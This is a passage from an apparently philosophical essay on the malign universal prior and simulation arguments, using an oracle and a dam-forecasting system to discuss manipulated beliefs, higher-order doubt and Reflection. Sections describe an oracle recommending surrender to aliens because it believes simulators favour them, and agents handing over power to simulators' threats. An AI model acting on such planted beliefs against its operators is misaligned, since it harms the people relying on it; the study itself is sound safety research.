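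Yudkowsky would keep AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. In a comment on the same page, Christiano calls this pretty futile for sophisticated AIs, since people can already imagine such scenarios. He is more optimistic about straightforward ways of preventing the problem. Yudkowsky also suggests safeguards that depend directly on what the AI senses, such as a switch that the programmers can press themselves, whatever the AI believes about who they are.

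### The oracle that advised surrender

The argument applies even to an AI with no ambitions of its own. In David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of their decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

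War looks like the better choice by any normal calculation, because the humans would win and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the oracle reasons that decisions this important are rare, and that simulating one takes little computing power if the simulation contains only the oracle and its observations. There could be millions of simulated decisions for every real one, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It thinks the most likely reason for creating such a simulation is to influence real oracles that reason in this way.

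The oracle then concludes that the simulators probably favour the aliens, because the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values are. The simulators would show it a disappointed president if it recommended war and a satisfied one if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval.

The humans have handed over a farmer's planet. The farmer objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it thinks he probably doesn't. Both may be reasoning correctly. The farmer knows from his own experience that he exists, so he can rule out a simulation that contains only the oracle. The oracle can't rule this out, because it has only his words.

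Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators would gain if humans ceded power to an AI that worked out the simulators' likely values and then served them.

### Short programs that contain simulators

The oracle compares the number of real decisions with the number of simulated ones. In an infinite universe there could be infinitely many of each, so the oracle would need to weight them. It could use the universal (Solomonoff) prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter program can produce.

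Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how it works. Take every program that prints a string of symbols without any input, and halve a program's weight for each additional bit of length. The prior probability of a string x is then proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it:

P(x) ∝ the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print x

We can predict the next symbol after 0101 by comparing the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

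A program's weight doesn't depend on how long it takes to run. To predict what a person will type next, a program could therefore simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. Simulating the universe may take less code than simulating the Earth, because the universe's starting conditions may be much simpler. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If this program were the shortest, those inhabitants would control much of the prediction. They could predict her typing correctly for years and then give a false prediction when someone relied on it for an important decision. This is why Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign.

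Xu guesses that a program would need only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a universe in which such agents evolve. He bases this on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce complicated patterns. He thinks the observations of someone who uses the prior for an important decision would contain far more information, at least a million bytes.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to mislead must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program can describe a universe in which agents evolve and decide to mislead, so nobody has to write the change into it. Another objection is that simulators with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu thinks a single simple universe might dominate any particular decision, because a program's weight falls so steeply as its length increases.

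### Wei Dai's comparison and Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai of the program lengths involved. Someone in a universe called Predictoria uses the universal prior to make predictions. The inhabitants of another universe, Adversaria, run a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Dai assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics. The shortest programs for the two explanations of what the predictor observes then consist of:

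| Explanation | Laws of physics | Starting conditions | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor is real | The same | Predictoria's | To the real planet |
| The predictor is simulated | The same | Adversaria's | To one simulation |

The simulators and their computers need no code of their own, because they arise from Adversaria's starting conditions. If the remaining parts are also about equally long, each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, and together the simulations outweigh it by a trillion to one.

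The weak point is the pointer, the label that picks out one simulation. Picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, and 40 extra bits would reduce a program's weight by a factor of about a trillion, which would cancel the advantage of running so many simulations. The simulators therefore need their simulations to be at least as easy to locate as the real planet.

Wyeth originally thought the universal prior was simply good reasoning. If it gave simulators serious weight, people should too, so there was no attack. He partly changed his mind when he saw that the prior includes no assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, the observations could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A program that describes the real world therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors or an animal's brain. A program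 that describes the simulators' universe can omit most of these bits, because the simulators want to influence only beings that make decisions.

People already know that anything making predictions about the universe must be a physical part of it, so getting their data from a brain is no evidence of simulators. Wyeth compares the error in the prior to arguing that God exists because it would otherwise be surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock.

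He still thinks the simulators would face many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life without having it written into the program. This has to happen fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment might take too much code. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators that they can't easily predict. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need to run far more simulations to include it. Someone in Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

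Charlie Steiner accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, as the title of his 2022 post says: "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It’s not a big deal." (indexed in *Malign Prior Arguments*). No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. Practical systems can at best approximate it, and with limited running time they leave out programs that simulate whole universes. A system could still reason about simulators in the abstract, as Matolcsi's oracle does, but it would have to guess what they wanted without running their universe. The simulators' advantage also shrinks if many people use the prior, because the program then has to specify which of them it is predicting.

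### When the belief is correct

The outsider who runs 999 copies changes the world, as the one who reinforced the dam did, and the system draws the right conclusion. But unlike reinforcing the dam, running copies doesn't make the valley safer. The table shows the average squared error of two forecasts of whether a system will see its dam hold.

| Forecast that the dam will hold | All 1,000 systems | The real system alone |
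|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If a system cares only about the accuracy of its predictions and can't tell which of the 1,000 it is, it should forecast 0.001. The operators depend on the real system, so they would be far better off with 0.95.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to call the belief an error. In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano says an AI that keeps wrongly predicting that it is in a simulation has failed to learn. Yudkowsky replies that if a superintelligence runs millions of copies, the AI's belief about them is correct. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. Engineers who audited the dam system would confirm that the copies existed and that the arithmetic was right. Christiano thinks calling such beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy.

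Dr. Evil's case suggests that a belief can be both correct and a means of manipulation, because everything in the message is true and the Philosophy Defense Force coerces him without deceiving him. If so, an agent that learns someone arranged for it to hold a belief still needs a separate reason to think the belief is inaccurate before giving it up.

The universal prior may supply such a reason, because it assigns a low probability to being run on a computer, a flaw that a better prior could avoid. But a better prior would not protect the dam system from an outsider who really ran 999 copies. The system's operators could instead ask how likely the dam is to hold if the readings come from a real dam. That probability is 0.95 however many copies there are. This is difficult because someone has to define "real" in a way the system can apply to every hypothesis it considers.

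### What a hundred quiet decisions can show

Christiano hopes that an AI which had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation would learn that it wasn't. Suppose the odds that the dam system is in a simulation are 999 to 1, and that simulators would visibly interfere after 10% of its decisions. A decision without interference has probability 0.9 in a simulation and 1 in the real world, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.9. After 100 of them, the odds are:

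999 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027 to 1

The probability of being in a simulation has fallen from 0.999 to about 0.03. If simulators interfered only 1% of the time, the probability would still be 0.997 after 100 decisions without interference, and it would take almost 700 such decisions to bring it down to 0.5.

If simulators wait for the decisive moment to intervene, uneventful decisions are equally probable whether or not the AI is in a simulation, so the odds stay at 999 to 1. The dam system could make thousands of routine water-level forecasts without learning whether someone would intervene during the flood. Christiano also warns that an AI's errors about simulations could occur in all its prediction systems at once, so even a few errors might be dangerous.

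Wyeth argues that Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation whose simulators will intervene. In the universal prior, a simulation hypothesis has to specify when the intervention will happen. There are only so many short programs, so the moments that a short program can pick out become rarer over time. But he admits that this learning could take many years, and that the fear of intervention might persist around important decisions.

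Dai describes another way around the learning reply. Simulators can stop each simulation some time after they interfere, then use the freed computing power to start a new one from a copy of the undisturbed world, so the number of copies with an undisturbed history never has to fall. If the dam system spreads its credence equally over everyone with its current memories, its odds stay at 999 to 1. It keeps assigning a probability of about 0.1 to interference, even though none ever happens in the real world.

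If the agent instead scores hypotheses by how well they predicted its own history, the restarts don't matter and the probability falls to 0.03, as before. Christiano favours this kind of learning and calls spreading probability equally over observers a critical learning failure. He points out that AIXI compares all predictors, including those that reject the simulation argument. But even scoring hypotheses by their past predictions can't distinguish two that make the same predictions until the flood.

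### Weighing each possibility by what is at stake

Matolcsi proposes keeping the probabilities but changing how they affect decisions. He thinks he may well be in a short simulation, particularly while writing about simulations, and that he might soon see a farewell message in the sky from the simulators. Yet he would refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear, because money is worthless to him if the simulation is about to end and can do the most good if he is in the real world. He therefore makes most decisions as if his world were real.

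Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of being real. One choice is worth 1,000,000 if it is real and nothing if it is simulated. The other is to obey the simulators, which earns a reward of 1 if it is simulated and nothing if it is real. The expected values are:

Acting as if real: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Obeying: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The agent should act as if it were real, even though it is almost certain that it isn't. Obeying is better only if the promised reward is more than about 1,001.

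Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake in the oracle story was asking for a probability when people cared about expected value. With the same stakes, the dam system could report a forecast that weights each possibility by both its probability and its importance. The real world gets a weight of 1,000 and the simulations get 0.999, so the weighted forecast that the dam will hold is about 0.949, compared with an unweighted probability of 0.001.

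This protects only an agent that has much more at stake in the real world. Nelson's AI cares about its own reward, and if it is real, it gains just 0.001 by being ruthless, so by the same calculation it should obey. Dr. Evil surrenders because torture would be just as bad for him if he were the duplicate. Matolcsi finds the case of selfish agents confusing and has no firm answer.

Simulators can also raise the stakes of decisions made inside a simulation. Matolcsi acknowledges that some simulations may be very large, and that simulators might reward their inhabitants in the outer universe, but he replies that deciding correctly would matter even more if the agent were in that outer universe. This reply is less helpful for a system responsible for one valley, because simulators could promise benefits to more people than live there. Such a system might do better to adopt a policy of refusing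 to act on beliefs that someone created to control it.

Weighing by stakes also requires an agent to know what it values. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes its goals from whoever it believes its programmers are. If it thinks simulators are typing its commands, it may measure the stakes by what the simulators want.

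## Whether an agent can judge its own beliefs from outside them

An agent can refuse to act on planted beliefs only if it can tell which ones they are. In the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, two readers disagreed about whether this is possible. One proposed that an agent could defeat manipulative simulators by refusing to do what they want. The other thought this made no sense for an agent whose beliefs had already been manipulated.

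### "Isn't this also a belief?"

An agent with a malign prior gives heavy weight to hypotheses in which someone else controls what it will see. The critic argued that these hypotheses don't look planted to the agent, because they are simply its beliefs about how the world is. "You need beliefs in order to choose actions", the critic wrote, so deciding that its beliefs are manipulated doesn't let an agent act independently of them. The critic also asked of that decision, "Isn't this also a belief?"

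The critic suggested describing the problem without simulations. In the critic's view, an agent with malign hypotheses would find that its model of the world, which it can't inspect, suddenly predicts enormous losses from almost every available action. If the dam system's model started to predict disaster after any forecast except "fails", the prediction would look the same whether simulators had caused it or the danger was real.

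The defender of refusal answered with a definition. Let O be everything that an agent A has observed, and q the hypothesis that A is in the real world. Let q_M be the hypothesis that M, an agent with different goals in a much simpler world, is simulating all of A's observations to gain influence over A. M is malign with respect to A if:

P(q | O) < P(q_M | O)

Apart from the simpler world, the outsider with 999 copies of the dam system fits this definition.

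M will simulate A only if it expects to gain influence. If A's reasoning ignores M's simulation, M has nothing to gain, and the defender concluded that the probability of q_M is then zero. The defender compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that you will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that reliably leaves the second box can be almost certain that the predictor foresaw this. What an agent would do therefore affects what it should believe about its situation.

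Suppose running copies of the dam system costs the outsider $10,000, and a false forecast of "fails" is worth $1 million to him. He expects a profit only if he thinks the system is more than 1% likely to give in. The system's refusal can therefore deter him without being certain, but only if he knows about it in advance. A secret policy of refusal might still protect the valley.

The critic replied that this reasoning needs a model of the situation, including who the outsider is and what he wants. The agent's only model comes from its prior, which might be malign. The defender's argument also required A to reason as if M's simulation didn't matter. The defender admitted that nobody had formalized this operation, and the critic couldn't see what it meant.

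The critic is right that a policy rests on beliefs, but these can differ from the beliefs it overrides. If engineers decide before they install the dam system that it will always assume its readings come from a real dam, the policy rests on what they believed then. An outsider who later convinces the system that it is a copy won't change its forecast. But this doesn't help an agent that already had a malign prior when it chose the policy. Refusal can also do harm, because a system that ignores predictions of enormous losses will ignore some that are true.

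Some agents can't keep to such a policy. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects given its current beliefs. A third commenter imagined aliens who provably promise to run trillions of simulations of such an agent and to reward the copies that do what the aliens want. If the agent works out that 99.9% of its copies are in these simulations, its best choice is to comply, even though its readiness to comply gave the aliens their reason to run the simulations.

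One reply was that experience should correct the agent, since it will notice if the reward never arrives. Threats can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed. The third commenter added that the agent may discover even a broken promise too late, after it has handed over all its power.

This commenter eventually decided that real AIs would probably escape for another reason, which is that the scam traps only a simple Bayesian reasoner with an unchangeable prior and fixed goals. Such a reasoner can fall for the scam even though it knows that the simulators are trying to scam it. The commenter expected the first superintelligent AIs to reason with rough common sense, as people do, and their successors to adopt a formal method only after working through problems like this one. But an agent that revises its prior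 needs some standard for deciding that the old prior was bad, and the revision helps only if the manipulator has left that standard alone.

### Using trusted beliefs to check suspect ones

An agent's belief that someone has planted a belief in it is also a belief, but it may not have been planted itself. If someone edits only the dam system's seepage code, for example, the system can still read a record of the edit and draw simple inferences from it.

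Suspicion can be reasonable even when it comes through the suspect part. Suppose the program that reads the system's logs displays the message "the log reader is corrupted". A corrupted reader would display this message half the time, and an intact one only 1% of the time. If the probability of corruption was 0.1 beforehand, it is now:

P(corrupted, given the message) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

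The system can believe the message without assuming that the reader works, because it has compared how probable the message would be from a corrupted reader and from an intact one. This answers the objection that a corrupted reader gives no reason to believe anything. The system can stay at 0.85 as long as it has no reason to doubt its arithmetic.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 2000 that evidence about a claim should include only what would matter to a reasoner with no computational limits. Such a reasoner would be certain of every logical truth, so the fact that some famous logicians reject one would not count as evidence against it. Field still thought that ordinary people should lose confidence when experts disagree with them.

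Christensen argues that, like the volunteer with the drugged coffee, even a perfect reasoner would have to lose confidence in her conclusions if she had powerful evidence that a drug was distorting her reasoning. If he is right, an agent has no fixed set of beliefs that it can always use to check the rest, and which beliefs it can use depends on what it has reason to suspect.

### Doubt about everything at once

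If the message instead concerns the whole dam system, including its arithmetic, and the probabilities are the same, the system calculates a 0.85 probability that its arithmetic is worthless. But it used that same arithmetic to calculate the 0.85. If it rejects that figure and returns to its earlier estimate of 0.1, then its arithmetic is probably fine, so it should accept the 0.85.

The system could look for a value between the two by weighting each answer by how far it trusts the arithmetic:

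x = (1 − x) × 0.85 + x × 0.1

The solution is just under 0.5, but the system would have found it using arithmetic that it now thinks has about an even chance of being worthless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a paradox in doubting all of one's own reasoning. A reason to do so seems to justify doubting everything, but one can reach that conclusion only by reasoning. Some philosophers infer that nothing could give an agent reason to doubt all its reasoning at once. But doubt comes in degrees, so they also have to explain cases where an agent has reason to doubt almost all of it. If someone corrupts nine of the dam system's ten parts, the tenth may be able to detect the corruption. If they corrupt the tenth as well, the system is worse off but seems to have less reason to doubt itself.

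This is less strange if we distinguish what has happened to the system from what it has reason to believe. If someone corrupts all ten parts, an engineer can discover this even though the system can't. But cases where the system still trusts some of its parts remain awkward. If it trusts only one, it has to use that part to judge the other nine, so even a small doubt about that part affects all of those judgments.

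### Learning that one is always wrong

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth very well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to get things wrong. They argue that learning that a faculty is unreliable calls for an extremely different response from learning that it is anti-reliable. They also prove limits on how mistaken anyone can reasonably think she is about a subject.

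Anti-reliability is easy to correct in a single step of reasoning. If the dam system knows that an outsider has made one of its outputs false, it can reverse that output. Correction is harder when the system learns that its final credence is anti-reliable, even after every correction. Suppose an engineer tells it that whichever answer it ends up favouring will be false. If its credence that the dam will hold is 0.95, it favours "holds", so it should conclude that the dam will fail. But if that credence drops to 0.05, it favours "fails", so it should conclude that the dam will hold. The engineer's warning gives the system a reason to change its credence unless that credence is 0.5, where it favours neither answer.

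A system that knows its own credence in a claim cannot think the answer it favours is more likely false than true. Let x be the system's credence that the dam will hold. If x is above 0.5, the system favours "holds", and its credence that this answer is false is 1 − x. If x is below 0.5, it favours "fails", and its credence that this answer is false is x. Neither value can be above 0.5. A system that is 0.95 confident of an answer, for example, can give only 0.05 to being wrong about it.

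A similar limit applies to squared error. A system with credence x expects an error of x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.25. If someone has made the system's confident forecasts consistently wrong, an engineer with the records might find an average error of 0.9, but the system can't expect its present forecast to do that badly. It may still doubt that the evidence supports the forecast, which is the separate question that divides level-splitters from their critics.

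Christensen describes a neurologist with a worse problem. A device makes people believe that their brains are in a state, S, if and only if they are not in it. The neurologist is extremely confident that the device works, and also that his brain is not in S. Then someone puts the device on his head and switches it on. If he doesn't believe that he is in S, even because he has suspended judgement, the device's reliability implies that he is. If he comes to believe it, the same reasoning implies that he isn't. Christensen says it isn't clear what should happen. By the limit above, a consistent neurologist who knows his own credences has to become less confident that the device works on him.

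Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people can sometimes rationally think of themselves as anti-experts, and describes cases where doing so makes them more rational. The limits above depend on the agent having consistent credences and knowing what they are, and people often fail to meet both conditions. Someone with a terrible sense of direction may keep feeling sure that the station is on the left, but do better by reminding himself that he is usually wrong.

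A computer system can be divided in the same way. One program might give the dam a 0.95 chance of holding while a second program classifies the first as anti-reliable. If the second program controls the final forecast, it can reverse the first one's answer. But if someone has also made the final forecast anti-reliable, the system would need a third program to correct it, and that program could be manipulated too.

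### Brains that form by chance

Some theories in physics raise a similar problem. They imply that the universe is so large or will last so long that particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a conscious brain with false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. If enough of them form, chance duplicates of any given person will far outnumber the original. Under Indifference, the principle Elga applied to Dr. Evil, someone who accepts such a theory should conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain. But then her memories of physics and astronomy are accidents, and she has lost her reasons for accepting the theory.

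The philosopher David Albert and the physicist Sean Carroll call this cognitive instability. Carroll thinks scientists should reject any theory in which most observers with data like ours are Boltzmann brains, even without empirical evidence against it. Rovelli and Wolpert make a related objection in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024). Physicists infer the laws of nature by assuming that their records of the past are reliable, so they contradict themselves if they then use those laws to conclude that the records are wrong.

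The contradiction shows that some part of the argument must be rejected, but not which part. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that no experiment could test the probability of being a Boltzmann brain the way experiments test the probabilities of quantum theory. Assigning this probability requires a principle from outside physics, such as Indifference. A person could therefore keep the physical theory and reject Indifference. She could also accept that the theory might be true but deny that anyone could have good reason to believe it.

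Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, adds that being confident one is *not* a Boltzmann brain also seems unstable. If a person trusts her memories, she has good evidence for the theory, and the theory implies that most of her duplicates formed by chance. Her confidence goes back and forth, as the dam system's estimate did between 0.85 and 0.1.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it disturbing that scientists should need a separate principle to reject theories in which nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains. He argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough if one can calculate how probable one's observations are under each theory. Suppose only one Boltzmann brain in a million has orderly experiences, while ordinary observers almost always do. Having orderly experiences then multiplies the odds against such a theory by about a million.

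But this calculation assumes that the right question is what a typical observer would experience. If the question is only whether anyone has these experiences, a large enough universe makes that almost certain, and the factor of a million disappears.

A suspicion of tampering is unstable in this way only if the tampering would make the evidence for that suspicion unreliable. The dam system has the physicists' problem if it concludes from its logs that someone forged all of them, but not if it suspects that someone forged only the strain readings. Simulators who copy the real world accurately until they intervene also leave most of the evidence intact, so an agent can't dismiss the idea that it is in such a simulation as self-refuting. The objection is stronger against Matolcsi's oracle, which thought it was in a simulation containing only itself and its observations. If the simulators might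 have invented those observations, the oracle has less reason to trust its beliefs about which values are common among civilizations.

### A principle of doubt applied to itself

Philosophers who accept higher-order defeat think that evidence of bad reasoning can take away a belief's justification. Critics object that this principle undermines itself, because higher-order evidence can also count against the principle. For example, if equally capable philosophers reject it, the principle implies that its supporters should become less confident in it.

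Suppose the dam system follows a rule for discounting suspect calculations, which lowers its forecast from 0.95 to 0.69. It then gets evidence that someone may have inserted the rule, and becomes 0.5 confident that it should be discounting at all. The rule still requires a forecast of 0.69, but averaging 0.69 and 0.95 to account for the system's doubts gives 0.82. The principle that evidence of tampering should change its beliefs now seems to support two incompatible forecasts.

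The system could also enter a loop. Suppose it stops following the rule and undoes everything it did because of the rule. If that includes doubting the rule, it will believe in the rule again. But the evidence against the rule is still there, so following the rule will lead it back to doubt.

Elga (2010) replies that principles of this kind are exempt from being undermined. He draws on David Lewis (1971) and Hartry Field (2000), who argue that an agent's most fundamental methods for forming beliefs must recommend themselves. Suppose the dam system relies on one manual for everything, and the manual gives a forecast of 0.69 but also recommends always using a rival manual, which gives 0.95. The system can't follow both pieces of advice, so a manual it relies on for everything can't recommend being replaced.

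This answers the charge that the exemption is arbitrary, because any fundamental method would need it. But a self-recommending method isn't necessarily a good one. An agent with a credence of 0.95 expects a squared error of 0.0475 from that credence and about 0.86 from a credence of 0.05. An agent with a credence of 0.05 expects the reverse. If an outsider changes the dam system's prior from 0.95 to 0.05, the new prior will be exactly as self-recommending as the old one. Testing for self-recommendation can expose an unstable method, but an outsider can easily install a bad method that passes the test.

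Sanford Goldberg, Zach Barnett and Will Fleisher have each suggested that philosophers can hold such a principle with some attitude other than belief. This seems natural for software, which can follow a rule without having any credence about it. But the problem returns if the system also considers whether the rule is rational and is meant to act on the answer.

Christensen replies that the loop starts only if we also assume that someone who rationally doubts the principle must stop following it and adopt whatever beliefs now seem most rational to her. The principle doesn't include this requirement, and he thinks we can reject it. If we do, the dam system should keep its forecast at 0.69 even if it thinks 0.82 would be more rational. The drawback is that this is epistemic akrasia. On Elga's view, by contrast, the system should follow the principle and also believe that it should.

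Christensen's answer is easier to build into a machine, because engineers can make a rule run whatever the system concludes about it. A fixed rule for discounting forecasts has the same strength and weakness as a policy of refusing to obey simulators. It still applies if someone manipulates the system's beliefs about it, but also if the system has correctly concluded that it is bad.

### When tampering is merely possible

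If agents have to set suspect reasoning aside, they might have almost nothing left to reason with. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that disagreement with advisers can't force someone to give up all her moral beliefs, because she would need independent grounds for thinking them unreliable. Without any of her moral beliefs, she doesn't have enough left to judge whether they were reliable, so she can doubt only some of them at a time.

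Katia Vavova and Christensen each point out that this depends on how one formulates Independence. A strict version requires agents to revise a belief to the extent that they lack good independent reason to trust it. A lenient version requires revision only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the belief is mistaken. They argue that the strict version leads to scepticism and the lenient one avoids it. For example, a person with no moral beliefs left to rely on has no independent reason either to trust or to distrust her moral judgement, so only the strict version requires her to revise her moral beliefs.

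The table applies both versions to the dam system, which had a prior of 0.5 and calculated 0.95.

| What the system can establish independently of the calculation | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| An outside audit found no tampering | About 0.95 | About 0.95 |
| Nothing about its reliability either way | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Someone with access forces "holds" in 1% of such cases | About 0.94 | About 0.94 |
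| Someone replaced the output with a random one | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The versions differ only in the second row, where the system has no independent information about its reliability. Every agent is eventually in that position, because it can't check all its reasoning without using some of it. Under the strict version, the system would also need an independent reason to trust its prior, the 0.5 in the table. If it applied the strict version to everything, it would have no probability left to use.

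The lenient version still requires an agent to take some unproven suspicions into account. If people with the kind of access recorded in the dam system's log sometimes misuse it, the log is some reason to distrust the output, and the right correction depends on how often they do. Records of misuse include only the cases that somebody noticed, so the true rate may be higher. The lenient version does rule out a large correction made only because tampering is conceivable.

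Its main weakness is that an outsider can exploit it by removing every independent sign that something is wrong. The system then has no reason to revise its forecast and stays at 0.95. Under the strict version, he could make the system useless without altering a single forecast, by destroying the records that gave it reason to trust its calculations.

Engineers can use different versions for different parts of the system. They could apply the strict version to the gauge readings, which a second team can easily check, and refuse to issue a forecast until that team has checked them. For basic arithmetic, they may have to settle for the lenient version inside the system, since any check it makes will also use arithmetic. They can still compare its results with those of another computer that the outsider can't reach.

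## Trust in one's own memory, past reasoning and future self

An agent that suspects its current estimate was manipulated could return to an earlier estimate or wait to make a new one. If the dam system doubts its code this afternoon, it might look up this morning's forecast or wait until engineers have checked the code overnight. In both cases it relies on itself at another time, when an outsider may also be able to tamper with it.

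### Deferring to a future opinion

People usually expect to know more tomorrow than they do today, so it seems sensible to treat tomorrow's opinion as an expert's. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle of this kind, which he had proposed in 1984 and calls Reflection. For an agent with precise credences, it is:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Cr₀ is the agent's current credence function, and Cr₁ is its credence function at some later time. On the supposition that its later credence in A will be r, the agent's current credence in A should be r. Rational Reflection concerned the credence that would be most rational rather than the one the agent will actually have.

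An agent that doesn't know what probability it will later assign to a claim should now assign the average of the probabilities it might later assign, weighted by how likely each one is. Before the dam system reads its gauges, it expects to end up at 0.95 or 0.05 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5, which is its prior.

Van Fraassen first argued for Reflection by showing that anyone who violates it will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose the system is 0.95 confident now that the dam will hold, but is sure that its confidence tomorrow will be 0.05. Today it would pay $95 for a bet that returns $100 if the dam holds, and tomorrow it would sell the same bet for $5, losing $90 whether or not the dam holds.

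By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on betting arguments. He instead imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. Under the forecaster's own manual, his morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. If the forecaster takes his work seriously, he can't be content with the evening figure.

### When someone will tamper with the later self

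Christensen objected to Reflection in 1991 with an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are sure you will take it before tomorrow, Reflection requires you to be 0.99 confident now that you can fly. But the fact that a drug will convince you of something is not evidence that it is true.

The dam system could face the same problem. Suppose it learns at noon that an outsider has a 0.4 chance of forcing the output "holds" this evening. It also knows it will have forgotten this warning by then, so it will trust the output. Its evening credence will therefore be 0.95 with probability 0.7 and 0.05 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.68. Reflection would require it to raise its forecast from 0.5 to 0.68 at noon, although it has learned nothing about the dam. An outsider could then change today's forecast just by telling the system his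 plans for tonight.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, works out when the principle holds. The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and that the evidence it updates on will be true. With a few idealizing assumptions, such as that the agent knows its own credences, Reflection then follows from the axioms of probability. LSQ violates either the first condition, by making people more confident than their evidence warrants, as an edit to the dam system's code could, or the second, by giving them false evidence, as forged readings would.

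For agents that can't meet these conditions, Briggs adds a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its later evidence will support. With LSQ, D is 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly, so the correction returns you to your present credence. The correction is smaller for an eloquent magician who can convince you that he knows how a fair coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he does know, and if he is guessing, he will be right half the time. Supposing that he will make you certain of heads, you should now be 0.95 confident of heads, so D is 0.05.

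In the dam example, the system at noon should treat an evening credence of 0.95 as 0.69, the figure it reached when it allowed for a forced output, so D is about 0.26. An evening credence of 0.05 needs no correction, because this outsider never forces "fails". The average of the corrected figures is 0.5, so the system has no reason to change its forecast at noon.

An agent should still take into account bad news that it expects but hasn't yet received. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a breakthrough, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects the new evidence to be true and expects to weigh it properly, she should already be less confident. Likewise, the dam system should lower its forecast now if it learns that tomorrow's genuine readings will be alarming.

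The correction may also help when an outsider replaces an agent's standards of reasoning. On Elga's view, an agent that applies its new standards perfectly may have no special reason to correct its beliefs afterwards. But if it knows about the change in advance, it can judge the new standards by the old ones. In Briggs's example, an agnostic considers enrolling at a university whose professors will probably turn her into a believer. She should defer to her future self if she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but she need not if she thinks it would corrupt her judgement.

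### Ulysses and the drugged gambler

Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would make him want to steer toward the rocks, which looks like another counterexample to Reflection. Van Fraassen still holds that the principle has no exceptions, and he gives two replies to such cases.

Van Fraassen thinks that if a person can still correct for the drug's influence, integrity requires her to commit to doing so. He compares her to people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt and who, when the condition gets worse, wait for a stronger pain before predicting it. If the drug leaves her unable to correct for its influence, he thinks what she says under it is no more her opinion than words planted by a hypnotist would be. Reflection then doesn't apply, because it covers only opinions that are really hers.

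Like Briggs's correction, this means in practice that the dam system should not defer to a forecast that someone may have forced. But the system will display 0.95 this evening whether or not the figure counts as its own opinion, and the operators need to know what to do with it.

The betting argument must still go wrong somewhere, because someone about to take LSQ can be exploited. She would sell a bet that pays $100 if she can fly for $1, then buy it back for $99 after taking the drug. Briggs argues that this loss reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. Her present beliefs are consistent, and one of them is that she will soon be unreasonable. To tell self-doubt from incoherence, Briggs asks whether someone could coherently suppose that the beliefs in question are all true together. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that this test sets an unreasonably high standard for coherence. Either way,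 she can avoid the loss by giving her wallet to a friend before she takes the drug.

### How a memory loses its value without changing

In Arntzenius's Shangri-La case, a traveller on the mountain path can foresee that when she arrives, she will be only 0.5 confident that she came that way, even though nobody takes a drug or reasons badly. Reflection would require her to be only 0.5 confident already, while she is looking at the mountains.

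Her loss of confidence doesn't depend on the guardians being sure to succeed. Let m be the probability that they manage to replace her memory if she comes by sea. Since the coin is fair, her credence when she arrives and remembers the mountains should be:

P(mountains | memory of mountains) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5m) = 1 / (1 + m)

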